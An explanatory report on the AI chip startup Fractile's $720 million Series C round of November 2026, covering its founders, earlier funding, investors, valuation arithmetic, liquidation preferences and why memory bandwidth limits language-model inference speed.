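# Fractile's £500 million funding round of November 2026

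## Fractile and how a venture funding round works

On 11 November 2026 Fractile, a British company that designs chips for running AI models, announced that it had raised $720 million (about £539 million). Four American venture capital firms led the round, and two public investors joined them: the Sovereign AI Fund (the UK government's venture fund for British AI companies) and the British Business Bank (the state-owned development bank). A person involved in the deal put the company's value at $7 billion, according to *UK-backed AI chip startup Fractile hits $7 billion valuation in funding round* (Tabahriti, 2026). Fractile has no product on sale and plans to launch its first commercial chip in 2027.

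### The company and its people

Walter Goodwin founded Fractile in 2022, while he was a doctoral student at the University of Oxford's Robotics Institute, and he is still its chief executive. This is the usual account, given in Evertiq's *UK chip startup Fractile raises $720 million in Series C* (2026). Yuhang Song, another Oxford doctoral student at the time, dates the start to 2021 and describes himself as a co-founder, the "leading founder at the time" and the chief technology officer, according to *Oxford AI star Song Yuhang returns to China* (2026), a South China Morning Post article carried by The Star. The dates could both be right, since a student project can come before the company that grows out of it, but the accounts differ on who counts as a founder. Fractile's website did not mention Song in May 2026.

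Song left in May 2024. Three people familiar with the situation told the news site Sifted that he left after concerns arose over his links to China, and two pointed to his time at a Chinese university with military ties, as Pratty wrote in *Chip maker Fractile to invest £100m in UK operations* (2026). The university is Beihang, in Beijing, where he took his first degree. Fractile's spokesperson said he left for "other technical and business interests". There is no suggestion that Song did anything wrong or that any intellectual property changed hands, as City AM's *China ties force co-founder exit at UK AI startup Fractile* noted. He is now an associate professor at Nanjing University.

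The episode has some bearing on Fractile's later fundraising. Suki Fuller, a startup adviser quoted by City AM, said American money is "effectively off the table" for a company with a founder or senior executive from one of the Chinese universities closest to the military. American firms later led Fractile's two largest rounds. But Fuller was describing the market in general, so the comment is not evidence of what any particular investor in Fractile asked for.

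Fractile had 14 employees when it first came to public notice in July 2024, and hoped to have 18 by the end of August, according to Kahn (2024), *Startup with ‘radical’ concept for AI chips emerges from stealth*. Its early recruits included senior people from Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, and from the British chip designers Arm and Imagination. By July 2026 the team had more than 100 people across hardware and software, according to a job advertisement, Fractile's *Developer Experience Engineer* (2026). The main offices are in London and Bristol. Verdict reported in May 2026 that the company also planned to enlarge its teams in the United States and in Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made.

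Fractile's chips are for inference, which means running a trained AI model to produce answers. Chips of this kind generate output faster than Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) but are less useful for training models, according to National Technology News' *British chipmaker Fractile completes $220m raise to accelerate product development*. The design places memory directly on top of the processing circuits. It is based on Goodwin's bet that the time the best models take to produce useful output will come to limit what they can achieve.

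### The money before November 2026

Fractile worked out of public view for two years before announcing a $15 million seed round in July 2024. A seed round is usually a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, when it may have little to show beyond its founders and a plan. Three investors led the round: Kindred Capital, a London venture firm; the NATO Innovation Fund, a venture fund financed by members of the alliance; and Oxford Science Enterprises, which invests in companies that come out of the university's research. Cocoa and Inovia Capital also took part, as did several individuals from the chip and AI industries, including Hermann Hauser, who co-founded Acorn Computers, and Amar Shah, who co-founded the self-driving company Wayve. Semiconductor Digest, which published the announcement, reported that Fractile had raised $17.5 million in total by then, so about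 $2.5 million must have come in earlier.

When these investors bought in, Fractile's design existed only in computer simulations. The company had not yet made a test chip, and Goodwin declined to tell Kahn exactly when production would begin. Kahn noted that a new chip design takes at least two years to reach full production, and that the needs of AI software may have changed by then. On Fractile's present schedule, its first commercial chip will arrive about three years after the seed announcement.

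In October 2024, two years before the state bought shares in the Series C, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government-sponsored research funder, awarded Fractile £5 million under a programme to cut the cost of AI hardware. According to Tech.eu's *Fractile receives £5M from ARIA Scaling Compute programme* (2024), Fractile was one of 12 recipients that shared almost £50 million. Song counts both the ARIA award and the full $17.5 million among the sums raised during his time at Fractile, although both were announced after he had left. If he is right, Fractile announced its early funding some months after securing it.

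At some point after the seed round, Fractile secured a further $22.5 million, which Sifted did not report until February 2026. Neither Pratty nor City AM names the round. It was probably a Series A, or part of one, since a Series A normally falls between a seed round and a Series B.

On 10 February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Fractile would spend £100 million in Britain over the next three years. The money was to come from the company, not the government, and would be used to enlarge its London and Bristol sites and open a hardware engineering facility in Bristol. According to Free Malaysia Today's *UK’s chipmaker Fractile plans US$136mil boost for AI chip production* (2026), staff at the new facility will assemble Fractile's chips into complete AI systems, and it will house a laboratory for testing software. Ministers promoted the plan heavily, and Computer Weekly's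 *Fractile expansion demonstrates UK growth opportunity* treated it as a showcase for the government's AI strategy.

Fractile's publicly known funding at the time was roughly $46 million, including the ARIA award, which was not enough to pay for its £100 million pledge (about $136 million). Pratty asked the company how it would secure the money and got no reply. By early May the press was reporting that Fractile wanted to raise $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion, so it plausibly already expected to raise much more when it made the pledge.

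Fractile raised slightly more than that. On 13 May 2026 it announced a $220 million Series B led jointly by Accel, Factorial Funds and Founders Fund. *Latham Advises Lead Investors on Fractile’s US$220 Million Funding Round* (2026), published by the law firm that acted for those three, lists six other participants (Conviction, Gigascale, O1A, Felicis, Buckley Ventures and 8VC) as well as existing investors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *London’s Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation* that the Series B valued the company at roughly $1 billion. UKTN's *Fractile raises £162.8m to boost AI inference chip development* (2026) converts the round to £162.8 million. That was about £60 million more than the British spending plan required, but the money also had to pay for bringing the first chips and systems to customers and for growth abroad.

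Investors had put about $260 million into Fractile by the summer of 2026, not counting the ARIA award. The November round raised more than two and a half times that amount.

### How a round works

A young chip company has to pay for years of engineering before it has anything to sell, and it owns little that a bank would accept as security for a loan, so it raises money by selling shares. In a funding round, the company creates new shares and a group of investors buys them at around the same time, usually at one price per share. The company spends the cash on salaries, test chips and manufacturing. Founders or early backers sometimes sell some of their own shares alongside a round, and the cash from those sales goes to them rather than to the company.

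The letters in Series A, Series B and Series C only mark the order of the rounds after the seed round. The company is usually larger and its shares more expensive at each one. Because a round has many buyers but one price, a lead investor examines the company, negotiates the price and terms, and usually supplies a large part of the money. The other investors then decide whether to invest on those terms. Several firms can share the lead role, as three did in Fractile's Series B and four in its Series C.

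A hypothetical company has 8 million shares, 6 million held by its founder and 2 million by seed investors, and wants to raise $10 million. After some bargaining, the founder and a lead investor agree that the company is worth $40 million before the new cash arrives. This is the pre-money valuation. Dividing it by the 8 million existing shares gives a price of $5 a share, so $10 million buys 2 million new shares. The lead investor buys 1.2 million of these for $6 million, and two smaller funds buy the rest at the same price. The company now has 10 million shares at $5 each, so its post-money valuation is $50 million. The post-money valuation always equals the pre-money valuation plus the new cash.

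| Owner | Shares before | Stake before | Shares after | Stake after | Value after, at $5 a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 6 million | 75% | 6 million | 60% | $30 million |
| Seed investors | 2 million | 25% | 2 million | 20% | $10 million |
| New investors | 0 | 0% | 2 million | 20% | $10 million |
| Total | 8 million | 100% | 10 million | 100% | $50 million |

The founder's stake has fallen from 75% to 60% even though she has sold no shares. Investors call this dilution. At the agreed price, her shares are worth $30 million both before and after the round, because she now owns a smaller part of a company with $10 million more in the bank. She does give up some of her voting power and part of any later gain.

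The investors in the example paid $10 million. The other $40 million of the $50 million post-money valuation is the value that their price implies for existing shares, which did not change hands. The valuation also treats all shares as alike, which they seldom are. Venture investors normally buy preferred stock, which carries rights that ordinary shares lack, so post-money valuations tend to overstate what a company is worth, as Rothschild & Co reported in its account of a ranking of venture firms.

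Suppose the company does well and new investors later pay $20 a share for 2.5 million new shares, or $50 million. The pre-money valuation is now $200 million (10 million shares at $20) and the post-money valuation is $250 million. The founder's stake drops again, to 48%, but her shares are worth $120 million. The post-money valuation has risen fivefold since the previous round, from $50 million to $250 million, while the share price has risen only fourfold, from $5 to $20. The valuation has risen more because it includes the $50 million that the new investors just paid in. Comparing the headline valuations of two successive rounds therefore overstates how well the earlier investors have done, and the error grows with the size of the new round.

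The size of the stake investors bought also depends on whether the reported valuation is pre-money or post-money. Stanciuc gives the Series B valuation as roughly $1 billion without specifying which. If it was post-money, Fractile was worth about $780 million before the deal, and the new shares made up 22% of the company. If it was pre-money, the company was worth about $1.22 billion afterwards, and the new shares made up 18%. Someone who owned 10% of Fractile before May and bought nothing in the round would have ended up with 7.8% in the first case and 8.2% in the second, before allowing for any shares the company issued to staff.

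Earlier owners can limit their dilution by buying some of the new shares, and investors often negotiate a right to do so. Founders Fund jointly led the Series B in May and invested again as a joint lead of the Series C in November, when each share cost several times as much.

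## How much was raised and who invested

Fractile put the total at $720 million. The government stated only a minimum amount, and a higher figure attributed to the company's share filings is unconfirmed. At least 22 investors took part, but the announcements do not include the amount each invested.

### From talks to announcement

On 19 August 2026, about three months after Fractile's Series B, Bloomberg reported that the company was in advanced talks to raise about $600 million at a pre-money valuation of $6.5 billion. Dina (2026) summarised the report for The Next Web in *Fractile in talks to raise at a $6.5bn valuation*. Bloomberg's sources, unnamed people familiar with the matter, warned that the round had not closed and that details could change. Fractile declined to comment, as did Anthropic, the AI developer that had just reached an initial agreement to buy Fractile's chips.

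According to Verdict, Bloomberg's sources had already named Lightspeed, Redpoint, Thrive Capital and Founders Fund as the four joint leads. The group that negotiates the price was therefore in place, or close to it, 12 weeks before the announcement. Neither Dina nor Verdict mentions a public investor at this stage, but that is only weak evidence that the state came in later, because news reports on unfinished deals seldom list everyone involved.

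Some of the $600 million was invested at a lower valuation than the rest, so those investors got more of the company for each dollar. Investors in a round usually all pay the same price, but there are two common exceptions. A company can sell shares to one group of investors, raise its price after good news, sell more to a second group and present both sales as a single round. Or an investor can pay early for shares to be issued later, at a discount to the next round's price. Dina and Verdict do not say which applied to Fractile, or how much money came in at the lower price.

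Fractile reportedly issued the new shares between 9 September and 23 October. These dates are unconfirmed but fit the rest of the chronology. If they are right, the investors owned their shares almost three weeks before the public announcement. Private companies often close a round and then wait for a convenient moment to publicise it.

The Telegraph first reported the state's involvement around the start of November. According to Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile*, the newspaper expected an announcement as early as the following week and put the round at around $700 million. The Telegraph also reported that the Sovereign AI Fund was investing "hundreds of millions of pounds", which the government has not confirmed.

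The announcement came on Wednesday 11 November, two weeks after the Budget. The government published its press release at 1 p.m., Fractile gave its own figures to Reuters, and Goodwin posted about the round on LinkedIn.

The reported size of the round grew from about $600 million in August to $720 million in November. The August figure was an estimate of what Fractile expected to raise. The extra $120 million may have come from investors who joined late, perhaps the public ones, but the four leads could equally have invested more.

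### Three figures for the sum

The official figure is the vaguest. *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), a joint press release from the Cabinet Office, the business department and the British Business Bank, describes a round "worth more than £500 million" but gives no exact amount in pounds or dollars.

Fractile told Reuters that it raised $720 million, and Goodwin repeated the figure in his LinkedIn post, according to *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (Mercer, 2026). At the exchange rate Reuters printed with its story, $1 to £0.7492, that is £539 million. This is consistent with the government's figure, because ministers gave a round minimum. A minimum in pounds also stays correct if the exchange rate moves a little.

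A figure of £577 million is less well supported. It is supposedly the total value of the Series C shares in Fractile's filings at Companies House, the UK's official register of companies, but this is unconfirmed. The filings would be better evidence than any press release. Within a month of issuing shares, a British company must file a return giving the number of shares and the amount paid for each, and multiplying the two gives the money raised. Fractile's returns are part of its Companies House entry, which opens with *Company Overview for FRACTILE LTD (14143636)*, where the number is the company's registration number.

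The £577 million figure, if correct, exceeds Fractile's own by £38 million, or about $50 million. Exchange rates probably cannot explain the whole gap. A dollar would have to be worth about £0.80 for $720 million to equal £577 million. It was worth about £0.74 in May, based on UKTN's conversion of the Series B, and about the same when Telecompaper converted the Telegraph's figures.

The remaining explanations are only possibilities:

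- Fractile may have taken some money before the Series C in exchange for a promise of shares. When it issued those shares, the filings would count them, while the company might leave the earlier money out of its headline. Bloomberg's report of investment at a lower valuation makes this plausible. However, its sources included that money in the $600 million, and Fractile may have included it in the $720 million too.
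- The company may have rounded down, or sold a few more shares after settling on the number it would announce.
- Someone adding up several returns may have counted the same shares twice, for example because the company filed a correction, or may have included shares that did not belong to the Series C.

Sales of existing shares would not help explain the gap. Companies sometimes count these sales in the headline figure, but the sales create no new shares, so they would make the total in the filings lower than $720 million, not higher.

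Fractile's figure is the best one to use until someone checks it against the filings, because it is precise, comes from the recipient of the money, and is consistent with the government's minimum. If the higher figure is correct, the round was only about 7% larger than Fractile said.

### The investors

Evertiq gives the fullest list from Fractile itself, with 19 named investors and unnamed "existing backers". HedgeCo.Net's *Fractile Raised $720 Million in a Series C* (2026) adds Accel, Conviction and Dragoneer, and credits the information to Georgian, a Canadian investment firm that took part in the Series C. Accel and Conviction had invested in May, so they are presumably among the unnamed existing backers. Dragoneer's status is less clear because it is on neither Fractile's list nor the list of Series B investors that Latham & Watkins published.

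| Type | Investors |
|---|---|
| Leads | Thrive Capital, Founders Fund, Lightspeed, Redpoint |
| Corporate investors | CapitalG, Shopify Ventures |
| Asset managers | BlackRock, T. Rowe Price |
| Investors in larger, later rounds | DST Global, Georgian, Dragoneer |
| Other venture firms and individuals | Balderton, 20VC, Bain Capital Ventures, SV Angel, Elad Gil |
| Returning backers, apart from Founders Fund | Accel, Conviction, Felicis, Gigascale Capital |
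| Public bodies | Sovereign AI Fund, British Business Bank |

The grouping is approximate, as several of these firms would fit in more than one row.

Of the four lead investors, Thrive Capital is based in New York and the other three in the San Francisco Bay Area. Venture capital firms like these raise money from institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, buy minority stakes in young companies, and hope to sell the stakes years later for many times what they paid. Most companies in a typical venture fund return little, so the fund depends on a few very large successes. Such a firm can reasonably back a chip that may fail, provided that success would be big enough.

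Thrive Capital concentrates its money more than most. In *thrive x*, a statement about one of its funds, the firm writes "We do not hedge" and describes choosing deliberately and committing deeply. The statement describes its general approach, is written to appeal to founders, and does not include how much it invested in Fractile.

Founders Fund is the only lead that also led the Series B. An existing shareholder knows more about the company than an outsider, so its decision to buy again at a much higher price is a good sign. But a high price also benefits Founders Fund by raising the paper value of the shares it already owns. The other three leads do not appear among the earlier investors. As new buyers, they had an incentive to negotiate a lower price, so their agreement to this one is more informative.

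Lead investors often ask for a board seat. Kindred Capital, which co-led the seed round, seems to have had one, since Companies House lists John Cassidy among Fractile's officers and gives Kindred's address for him. Companies must report new directors to Companies House, so any seat a Series C lead has taken should appear there.

The government said much less than the company about the private investors. The Cabinet Office's press release named only CapitalG, Lightspeed and Redpoint, in what it presented as a partial list, and did not identify any investor as a lead. It left out Thrive and Founders Fund, half of the group that led the deal, without explaining why. Someone who read only the press release could easily think that the two public bodies had put the round together.

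CapitalG belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Shopify Ventures belongs to the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify. Corporate investors usually want a financial return, but they may also want an early look at technology that the parent company could buy or might have to compete with. Alphabet could be either a customer or a competitor, since Google runs AI models on an enormous scale and designs its own chips for them. There is no public sign that CapitalG's investment came with an order for Fractile's chips.

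**Asset managers and later-stage investors.** BlackRock and T. Rowe Price mainly manage portfolios of listed shares and bonds for savers and institutions. Firms like these buy shares in private companies that they expect to list on the stock market within a few years. DST Global, Georgian and Dragoneer also tend to invest once a company is raising large sums. Such investors can usually look at sales figures before they decide, but Fractile has none, so they took a risk closer to the kind venture firms specialise in. HedgeCo.Net describes the round as part of a wider return of public-market investors to large AI hardware deals, and warns that rounds of this size before any revenue concentrate risk in a handful of companies.

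The asset managers may eventually disclose some details of their stakes. American mutual funds must regularly publish their holdings, including shares in private companies and the value they assign to those shares. If BlackRock or T. Rowe Price bought Fractile shares through a mutual fund, that fund's filings would show how many it holds. Both firms also run private funds, which disclose far less.

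**Other venture firms and individuals.** Balderton and 20VC, both London venture firms, are the most prominent private British investors in the round. Phil Chambers, a partner at Balderton, said that Fractile's advantage came from stacking memory on top of logic and from controlling every layer of the system, from the silicon to the software, according to Evertiq. Bain Capital Ventures is the venture arm of the American investment firm Bain Capital. SV Angel and Elad Gil, an individual investor, are both known for backing very young technology companies and appear less often in rounds this large. They may have put in comparatively small amounts. Companies sometimes include such investors for the introductions they can make.

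Accel, Conviction, Felicis and Gigascale Capital had all invested in May, and investing again in November helped them limit the dilution of their stakes. Felicis' *Series B Fractile*, written when the firm first invested, praised the team's technical credibility and called the company's goal a "moonshot" of exactly the kind Felicis existed to fund. Felicis evidently saw Fractile as a risky investment in May, when the company was valued at about a seventh of what it was in November.

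The published names of Series C investors also do not include Factorial Funds, which jointly led the Series B, or the three firms behind the seed round (Kindred Capital, the NATO Innovation Fund and Oxford Science Enterprises), which also took part in the Series B (The Next Web, 2026). Pat Gelsinger, the former chief executive of Intel, is not named either, though The Next Web had listed him as an individual investor and adviser. They may all be among the unnamed "existing backers". If they did stay out, they had not necessarily lost confidence, as small early-stage funds often cannot afford to maintain their percentage stakes when the price rises this quickly.

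The Sovereign AI Fund and the British Business Bank are public bodies that, like the other investors, want a return, but they also have policy aims. The Cabinet Office says the bank's job is to help innovative businesses find the finance to start, grow and stay in the UK. The Sovereign AI Fund is meant to build British AI capabilities. Mercer noted that the government did not disclose how much either contributed.

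The private contributions are just as unclear. The four lead investors together may well have provided most of the $720 million, but this is inferred from normal practice. The returns a British company files when it issues shares do not have to name the buyers. The company must, however, report changes in its shareholders once a year, and Fractile's next update should show how many shares each registered owner holds. Combined with the price per share in the earlier returns, this would allow a fair estimate of what each investor paid. The estimate would be inexact if some investors did buy at a lower price or hold their shares through an intermediary.

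### What the money is for

Goodwin said the money would help Fractile ship its chips sooner, according to Mercer, but he gave no delivery date more specific than 2027. HedgeCo.Net reports that the investors expect the money to bring the first products to customers, with production increasing in the second half of 2027.

The purpose has hardly changed since the Series B in May. The company may have needed more money than it had planned for, or it may have taken advantage of investors' enthusiasm after the Anthropic agreement. Both could be true. A chip company has good reasons to raise money before it needs to. It must pay for test chips, and correct any faults they reveal, before it can sell anything. Then it has to order manufacturing capacity and components months before customers pay for the finished systems, so a large order can increase a young company's need for cash.

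Neither Fractile nor the government broke down the spending in the announcements. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, mentioned the company's plans to expand in Bristol, which were already part of its £100 million British spending plan. The Series C raised more than five times that amount, so Fractile can now afford the plan. It is unclear how much of the rest it will spend in Britain, particularly as some of the largest costs of making an advanced chip are likely to arise abroad.

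## What the $7 billion valuation means

The new investors' $720 million bought roughly a tenth of Fractile, if the company was worth about $7 billion including that money. Fractile has not confirmed that valuation, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Fractile's $720M Series C and the UK bid for AI inference silicon* (2026), and the only official figure is a minimum. The press has also reported $6.5 billion, but this is probably the valuation before the new money.

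### The reported figures

The Cabinet Office press release values the company at "over £5 billion". The figure is vague but well sourced, because the British Business Bank, which helped issue the release, bought shares in the round and so knew the price.

The $7 billion figure comes from unnamed sources. Tabahriti attributes it to one person involved in the deal. On the day of the announcement, Stanciuc reported that the Financial Times had given the same figure, citing people familiar with the deal. The matching reports are somewhat reassuring, though the two news organisations may have spoken to the same person.

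Bloomberg reported a pre-money valuation of $6.5 billion in August. The Telegraph also gave a $6.5 billion figure around the start of November, but Telecompaper's summary of that article does not specify whether it was pre-money or post-money.

At the exchange rate Reuters printed, $7 billion is £5.24 billion, which is above the government's minimum of £5 billion, but $6.5 billion is only £4.87 billion. A dollar would have to be worth about 77p for $6.5 billion to reach the minimum, and it was worth about 75p, so $6.5 billion is very unlikely to be the post-money valuation. It fits well as a pre-money valuation, because adding $720 million gives $7.22 billion (£5.41 billion), which a journalist or a source could easily round to $7 billion.

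If the post-money valuation was exactly $7 billion, the pre-money valuation was $6.28 billion, $220 million below Bloomberg's figure. The difference could be due to rounding or to the shares that some investors bought at a lower valuation. If investors paid $220 million for such shares early on, and Bloomberg's sources included those shares in the $6.5 billion pre-money figure, the remaining $500 million would bring the total to exactly $7 billion. The split between cheaper and full-price shares is not public, so this only shows that the two figures could both be exact.

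The $7 billion could also be the pre-money valuation, which would make Fractile worth $7.72 billion after the round, but this is less likely. An unlabelled valuation is usually post-money, and HedgeCo.Net's *Fractile Raised $720 Million in a Series C* calls the $7 billion post-money, although HedgeCo.Net is a minor trade site and does not explain the basis for this. If $7 billion were pre-money, Bloomberg's lower pre-money figure would also need another explanation, such as a price increase after August.

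The table shows all three possibilities. The last two columns compare the share price with the price in May, when the Series B valued Fractile at roughly $1 billion.

| Assumption | Pre-money | Post-money | Post-money in pounds | New investors' stake | Price rise if May's $1 billion was post-money | Price rise if May's $1 billion was pre-money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 billion is post-money | $6.28 billion | $7.00 billion | £5.24 billion | 10.3% | 6.3 times | 5.1 times |
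| $6.5 billion is pre-money | $6.50 billion | $7.22 billion | £5.41 billion | 10.0% | 6.5 times | 5.3 times |
| $7 billion is pre-money | $7.00 billion | $7.72 billion | £5.78 billion | 9.3% | 7.0 times | 5.7 times |

Whether the $7 billion is pre-money or post-money makes little difference to the new investors' stake, which is between 9% and just over 10% in every case. The calculations below assume it is post-money.

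### The rise since May

Fractile's headline valuation rose sevenfold in six months, from $1 billion to $7 billion, but $720 million of that increase is new cash from the Series C. Without that cash, the company was valued at $6.28 billion just before the round. If the $1 billion Series B valuation was post-money, meaning it included the cash raised in that round, the price of an existing share rose about 6.3 times.

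The Series B investors paid $220 million for shares that are worth about $1.38 billion on paper at the Series C price. All the shares that existed before the Series C gained about $5.3 billion in total, more than seven times the cash the round raised, but Fractile cannot spend that gain.

The rise in the share price may well be smaller than 6.3 times. If the $1 billion valuation in May was pre-money, the rise would be 5.1 times. Young companies also set shares aside for staff, and valuations normally include them. If Fractile has increased its share count by 5% this way since May, the rise would be 6.0 times. The May valuation is also approximate. If it was $1.1 billion post-money, the rise would be 5.7 times.

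Dina wrote in August that the talks valued Fractile at more than six times its May valuation. Because that multiple uses a pre-money figure, it is closer to a share's gain in value than the sevenfold multiple is.

### Why Fractile may be worth less than $7 billion

The $7 billion valuation is based on the price investors paid for about a tenth of the company, not on an offer for all of it. Those investors were the ones most optimistic about Fractile. People who think a listed company is overpriced can bet against its shares, which tends to push the price down, but they have no practical way to do this with a private company like this one.

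The $7 billion headline figure probably also reflects the highest price anyone paid, because some of the money came in at a lower valuation, as Verdict noted in August. As a hypothetical example, suppose $120 million of the $720 million bought shares at half price. Those investors would have received as many shares as $240 million would buy at the full price, and the new investors together would own 12% of Fractile instead of 10.3%. Paying $720 million for 12% implies a valuation of $6 billion. A discount of any size would lower the implied valuation.

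Another reason is that the new shares may carry better rights than the old ones. The most important is usually a liquidation preference, which entitles an investor to be repaid first if the company is sold or wound up. In the most common version, the investor receives either its original money back or its percentage of the proceeds, whichever is larger.

Suppose the Series C investors hold this kind of preference, it ranks ahead of all other shares, and another company buys Fractile for $1 billion. Without the preference, they would receive 10.3% of the price, or $103 million. With it, they would get back their full $720 million, and everyone else would share $280 million instead of $897 million.

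| Sale price | Series C investors, without preference | Series C investors, with preference | Everyone else, without preference | Everyone else, with preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $21 million | $200 million | $179 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $103 million | $720 million | $897 million | $280 million |
| $3 billion | $309 million | $720 million | $2.69 billion | $2.28 billion |
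| $7 billion | $720 million | $720 million | $6.28 billion | $6.28 billion |
| $14 billion | $1.44 billion | $1.44 billion | $12.56 billion | $12.56 billion |

The preference makes a difference at any sale price below $7 billion. Above that, the investors do better by taking their percentage.

Founders and employees usually hold ordinary shares, which have no such protection, so they can receive very little even when the company sells for a high price. Earlier investors had put about $260 million into Fractile. If they also have preferences and claim their money back in the $1 billion sale, investors would take $980 million in all, leaving $20 million for holders of ordinary shares.

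An investor with a preference is therefore buying a tenth of the company plus some protection against losses, and the price per share covers both. Multiplying that price by all the shares, including those without the protection, overstates the company's value. The protection is worth little, though, if Fractile fails with almost nothing left to sell, and it normally ends when a company lists on the stock market, because preferred shares then convert into ordinary ones.

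Some investors also negotiate protection against a low listing price. The American payments company Square sold preferred shares at $15.46 each in 2014 and listed at $9 a year later. Square had guaranteed the 2014 investors a return, so it had to give them extra shares to make up the difference, which diluted its other shareholders.

Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, two finance professors, measured the effect of such terms in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They took the share terms of 135 American unicorns (private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion) from legal filings and valued each class of share separately, using a model similar to those for pricing stock options. The reported valuations were on average 48% higher than the model's values, and by the model 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. Ordinary shares were overvalued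 by 56%. The terms varied widely in generosity. About 30% of the companies had ranked their newest investors ahead of all others, and 15% had guaranteed them a return in a stock market listing.

If Fractile's valuation were also overstated by 48%, the company would be worth about $4.7 billion. This figure illustrates the possible scale but is not an estimate for Fractile, because the overstatement depends on each company's terms. The overstatement could be much smaller if all investors shared a simple preference equally.

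The announcements of the round do not mention share terms. Most of these should be in Fractile's articles of association, the company's rulebook, which is public at Companies House. A British company that amends its articles must file the new version within 15 days. The articles should state whether the Series C shares rank ahead of earlier ones, whether their holders get back exactly what they paid or some multiple of it, and whether they can then also share in the rest of the proceeds. That last right would be much more generous to them than the terms in the table. Investors may also have rights under a private shareholders' agreement, such as vetoes over a sale.

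### Is the price reasonable?

Investors often value an established company at a multiple of its sales or profits. Fractile has disclosed no revenue, so its investors had to estimate what the company could be worth if its chip succeeds, and how likely that is.

If investors want an average return of 25% a year for five years, Fractile would have to be worth about $21 billion by the end of that time, averaged over good and bad outcomes. If it has a one in four chance of success and is otherwise worthless, it would have to be worth about $85 billion if it succeeds. With an even chance, about $43 billion would be enough. Both figures should be higher, because Fractile will probably sell more shares in the meantime and dilute today's investors.

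These targets are demanding but not absurd for a chip company, given that Nvidia is worth trillions of dollars. HedgeCo.Net interprets the round as a sign that investors expect inference costs to shape the next phase of AI spending more than training costs. If they are right, a company with a small share of the inference chip market could be worth tens of billions of dollars. Even in a growing market, though, Fractile still has to win customers from Nvidia and from other companies that are improving their own chips.

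A more specific objection is that Fractile's valuation rose about sixfold in a few months while the company still had nothing on sale. Nexithon Technologies similarly argues that money is arriving faster than the chips it is supposed to pay for, and Stanciuc notes that the valuation rests on technology and prototypes.

A large jump in valuation can be rational when the starting chance of success is low. A company with a 4% chance of being worth $25 billion is worth $1 billion. If that chance rises to 25%, the company is worth $6.25 billion, even though it will still probably fail. According to Dina, the main reason for the jump was an initial agreement to sell about $250 million of chips to Anthropic. A first customer like Anthropic could reasonably change investors' estimates a great deal, because it is evidence that someone with expertise wants the product.

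The order may not justify such a large increase in the valuation. The valuation is 28 times the order, and an initial agreement does not prove that the chip will work or that Fractile can make it in volume. Investors may also have undervalued Fractile in May, in which case the increase overstates how much its prospects have improved.

Investors who wait for a working chip will probably have to pay more. That is a good reason to invest early, but it does not justify any particular price. Three new lead investors agreed to this price, which is better evidence for the valuation because they had every reason to bargain. It would be weaker evidence if they have a strong liquidation preference, since they would then lose nothing in a sale at, say, $2 billion.

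The last venture boom gives reason for caution. Rothschild & Co's *Growth Equity Update* (2026) cites estimates by the data firm PitchBook that American startups which last raised money in 2021 are now worth 68% less on average. Of the 857 American unicorns, almost half have not raised money in three years, and PitchBook estimates that about 220 have fallen below $1 billion. Many still carry their old headline valuations because they have not raised a new round since.

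A 68% fall would take Fractile from $7 billion to about $2.2 billion. This is probably too pessimistic as a forecast, because the average leaves out companies that did well enough after 2021 to raise money again, but it shows how far a valuation can exceed what buyers would pay. In a sale at $2.2 billion, Series C investors with the simple preference would get all their money back. Series B investors would still make a profit, because they paid much less per share. Employees who joined after the Series C, with share options priced close to the new valuation, could end up with nothing.

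The $7 billion valuation seems defensible as a bet on a small chance of a very large success. It does not mean that the investors think Fractile will probably succeed.

### The November fall in AI shares

Investors valued Fractile, an unproven chip company, at $7 billion before shares in listed AI companies fell sharply in early November. Fractile announced the round shortly after the fall, but it had reportedly issued the new shares between 9 September and 23 October. Bloomberg had reported almost the same valuation even earlier, on 19 August.

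The announcement is therefore weak evidence of what investors would have paid on 11 November. If the reported dates are right, they already owned the shares by then, so their going ahead does not show that they were unworried by the fall.

The price of a listed company changes every trading day, while Fractile's headline valuation will stay at $7 billion until it sells more shares or someone publishes a new estimate. If investors now paid a quarter less per share, Fractile would be worth $5.25 billion, and each share would still be worth 4.7 times what it was in May. Fractile may have been less affected than listed chip companies, since its value depends mostly on whether its chip works. But it will probably need to raise money again, which will be harder if investors have become more reluctant to fund AI hardware.

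If BlackRock or T. Rowe Price holds Fractile shares through an American mutual fund, a lower valuation could first appear in that fund's published holdings, well before Fractile's next funding round.

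## The chip, its claimed speed and its first customer

Fractile is designing its chip to read data from memory much faster than a GPU can. Goodwin claims this could make inference up to 10 times faster, because reading data from memory takes up most of the time needed to generate text. As Stanciuc pointed out in November, Fractile has yet to demonstrate this speedup in a production chip.

### Why memory limits the speed of text generation

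A language model handles text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. It processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then writes its answer one token at a time (decode). Ma and Patterson (2026) explain why GPUs suit prefill better than decode in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. Prefill involves a lot of arithmetic that a GPU can do in parallel. In decode, each token depends on the one before it, and the GPU mostly waits for data.

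Much of that data consists of the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. To produce a token, the chip fetches the weights from memory, multiplies them by numbers that represent the text so far, and picks the next token from the result. The processor can hold only a small part of the weights, so it has to fetch them all again for the next token.

Suppose a model uses 100 GB of weights for each token and a chip can read 8 TB a second, about as much as one of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Reading the weights takes one eightieth of a second, so one user can get at most 80 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. With ten times the memory bandwidth, the limit would be 800 tokens a second.

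Only the active weights, the ones the model uses for that token, count towards this limit. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use a few of their parts at a time. Such a model might read only 100 GB of its 1 TB of weights per token, but the system still needs enough memory for all of them.

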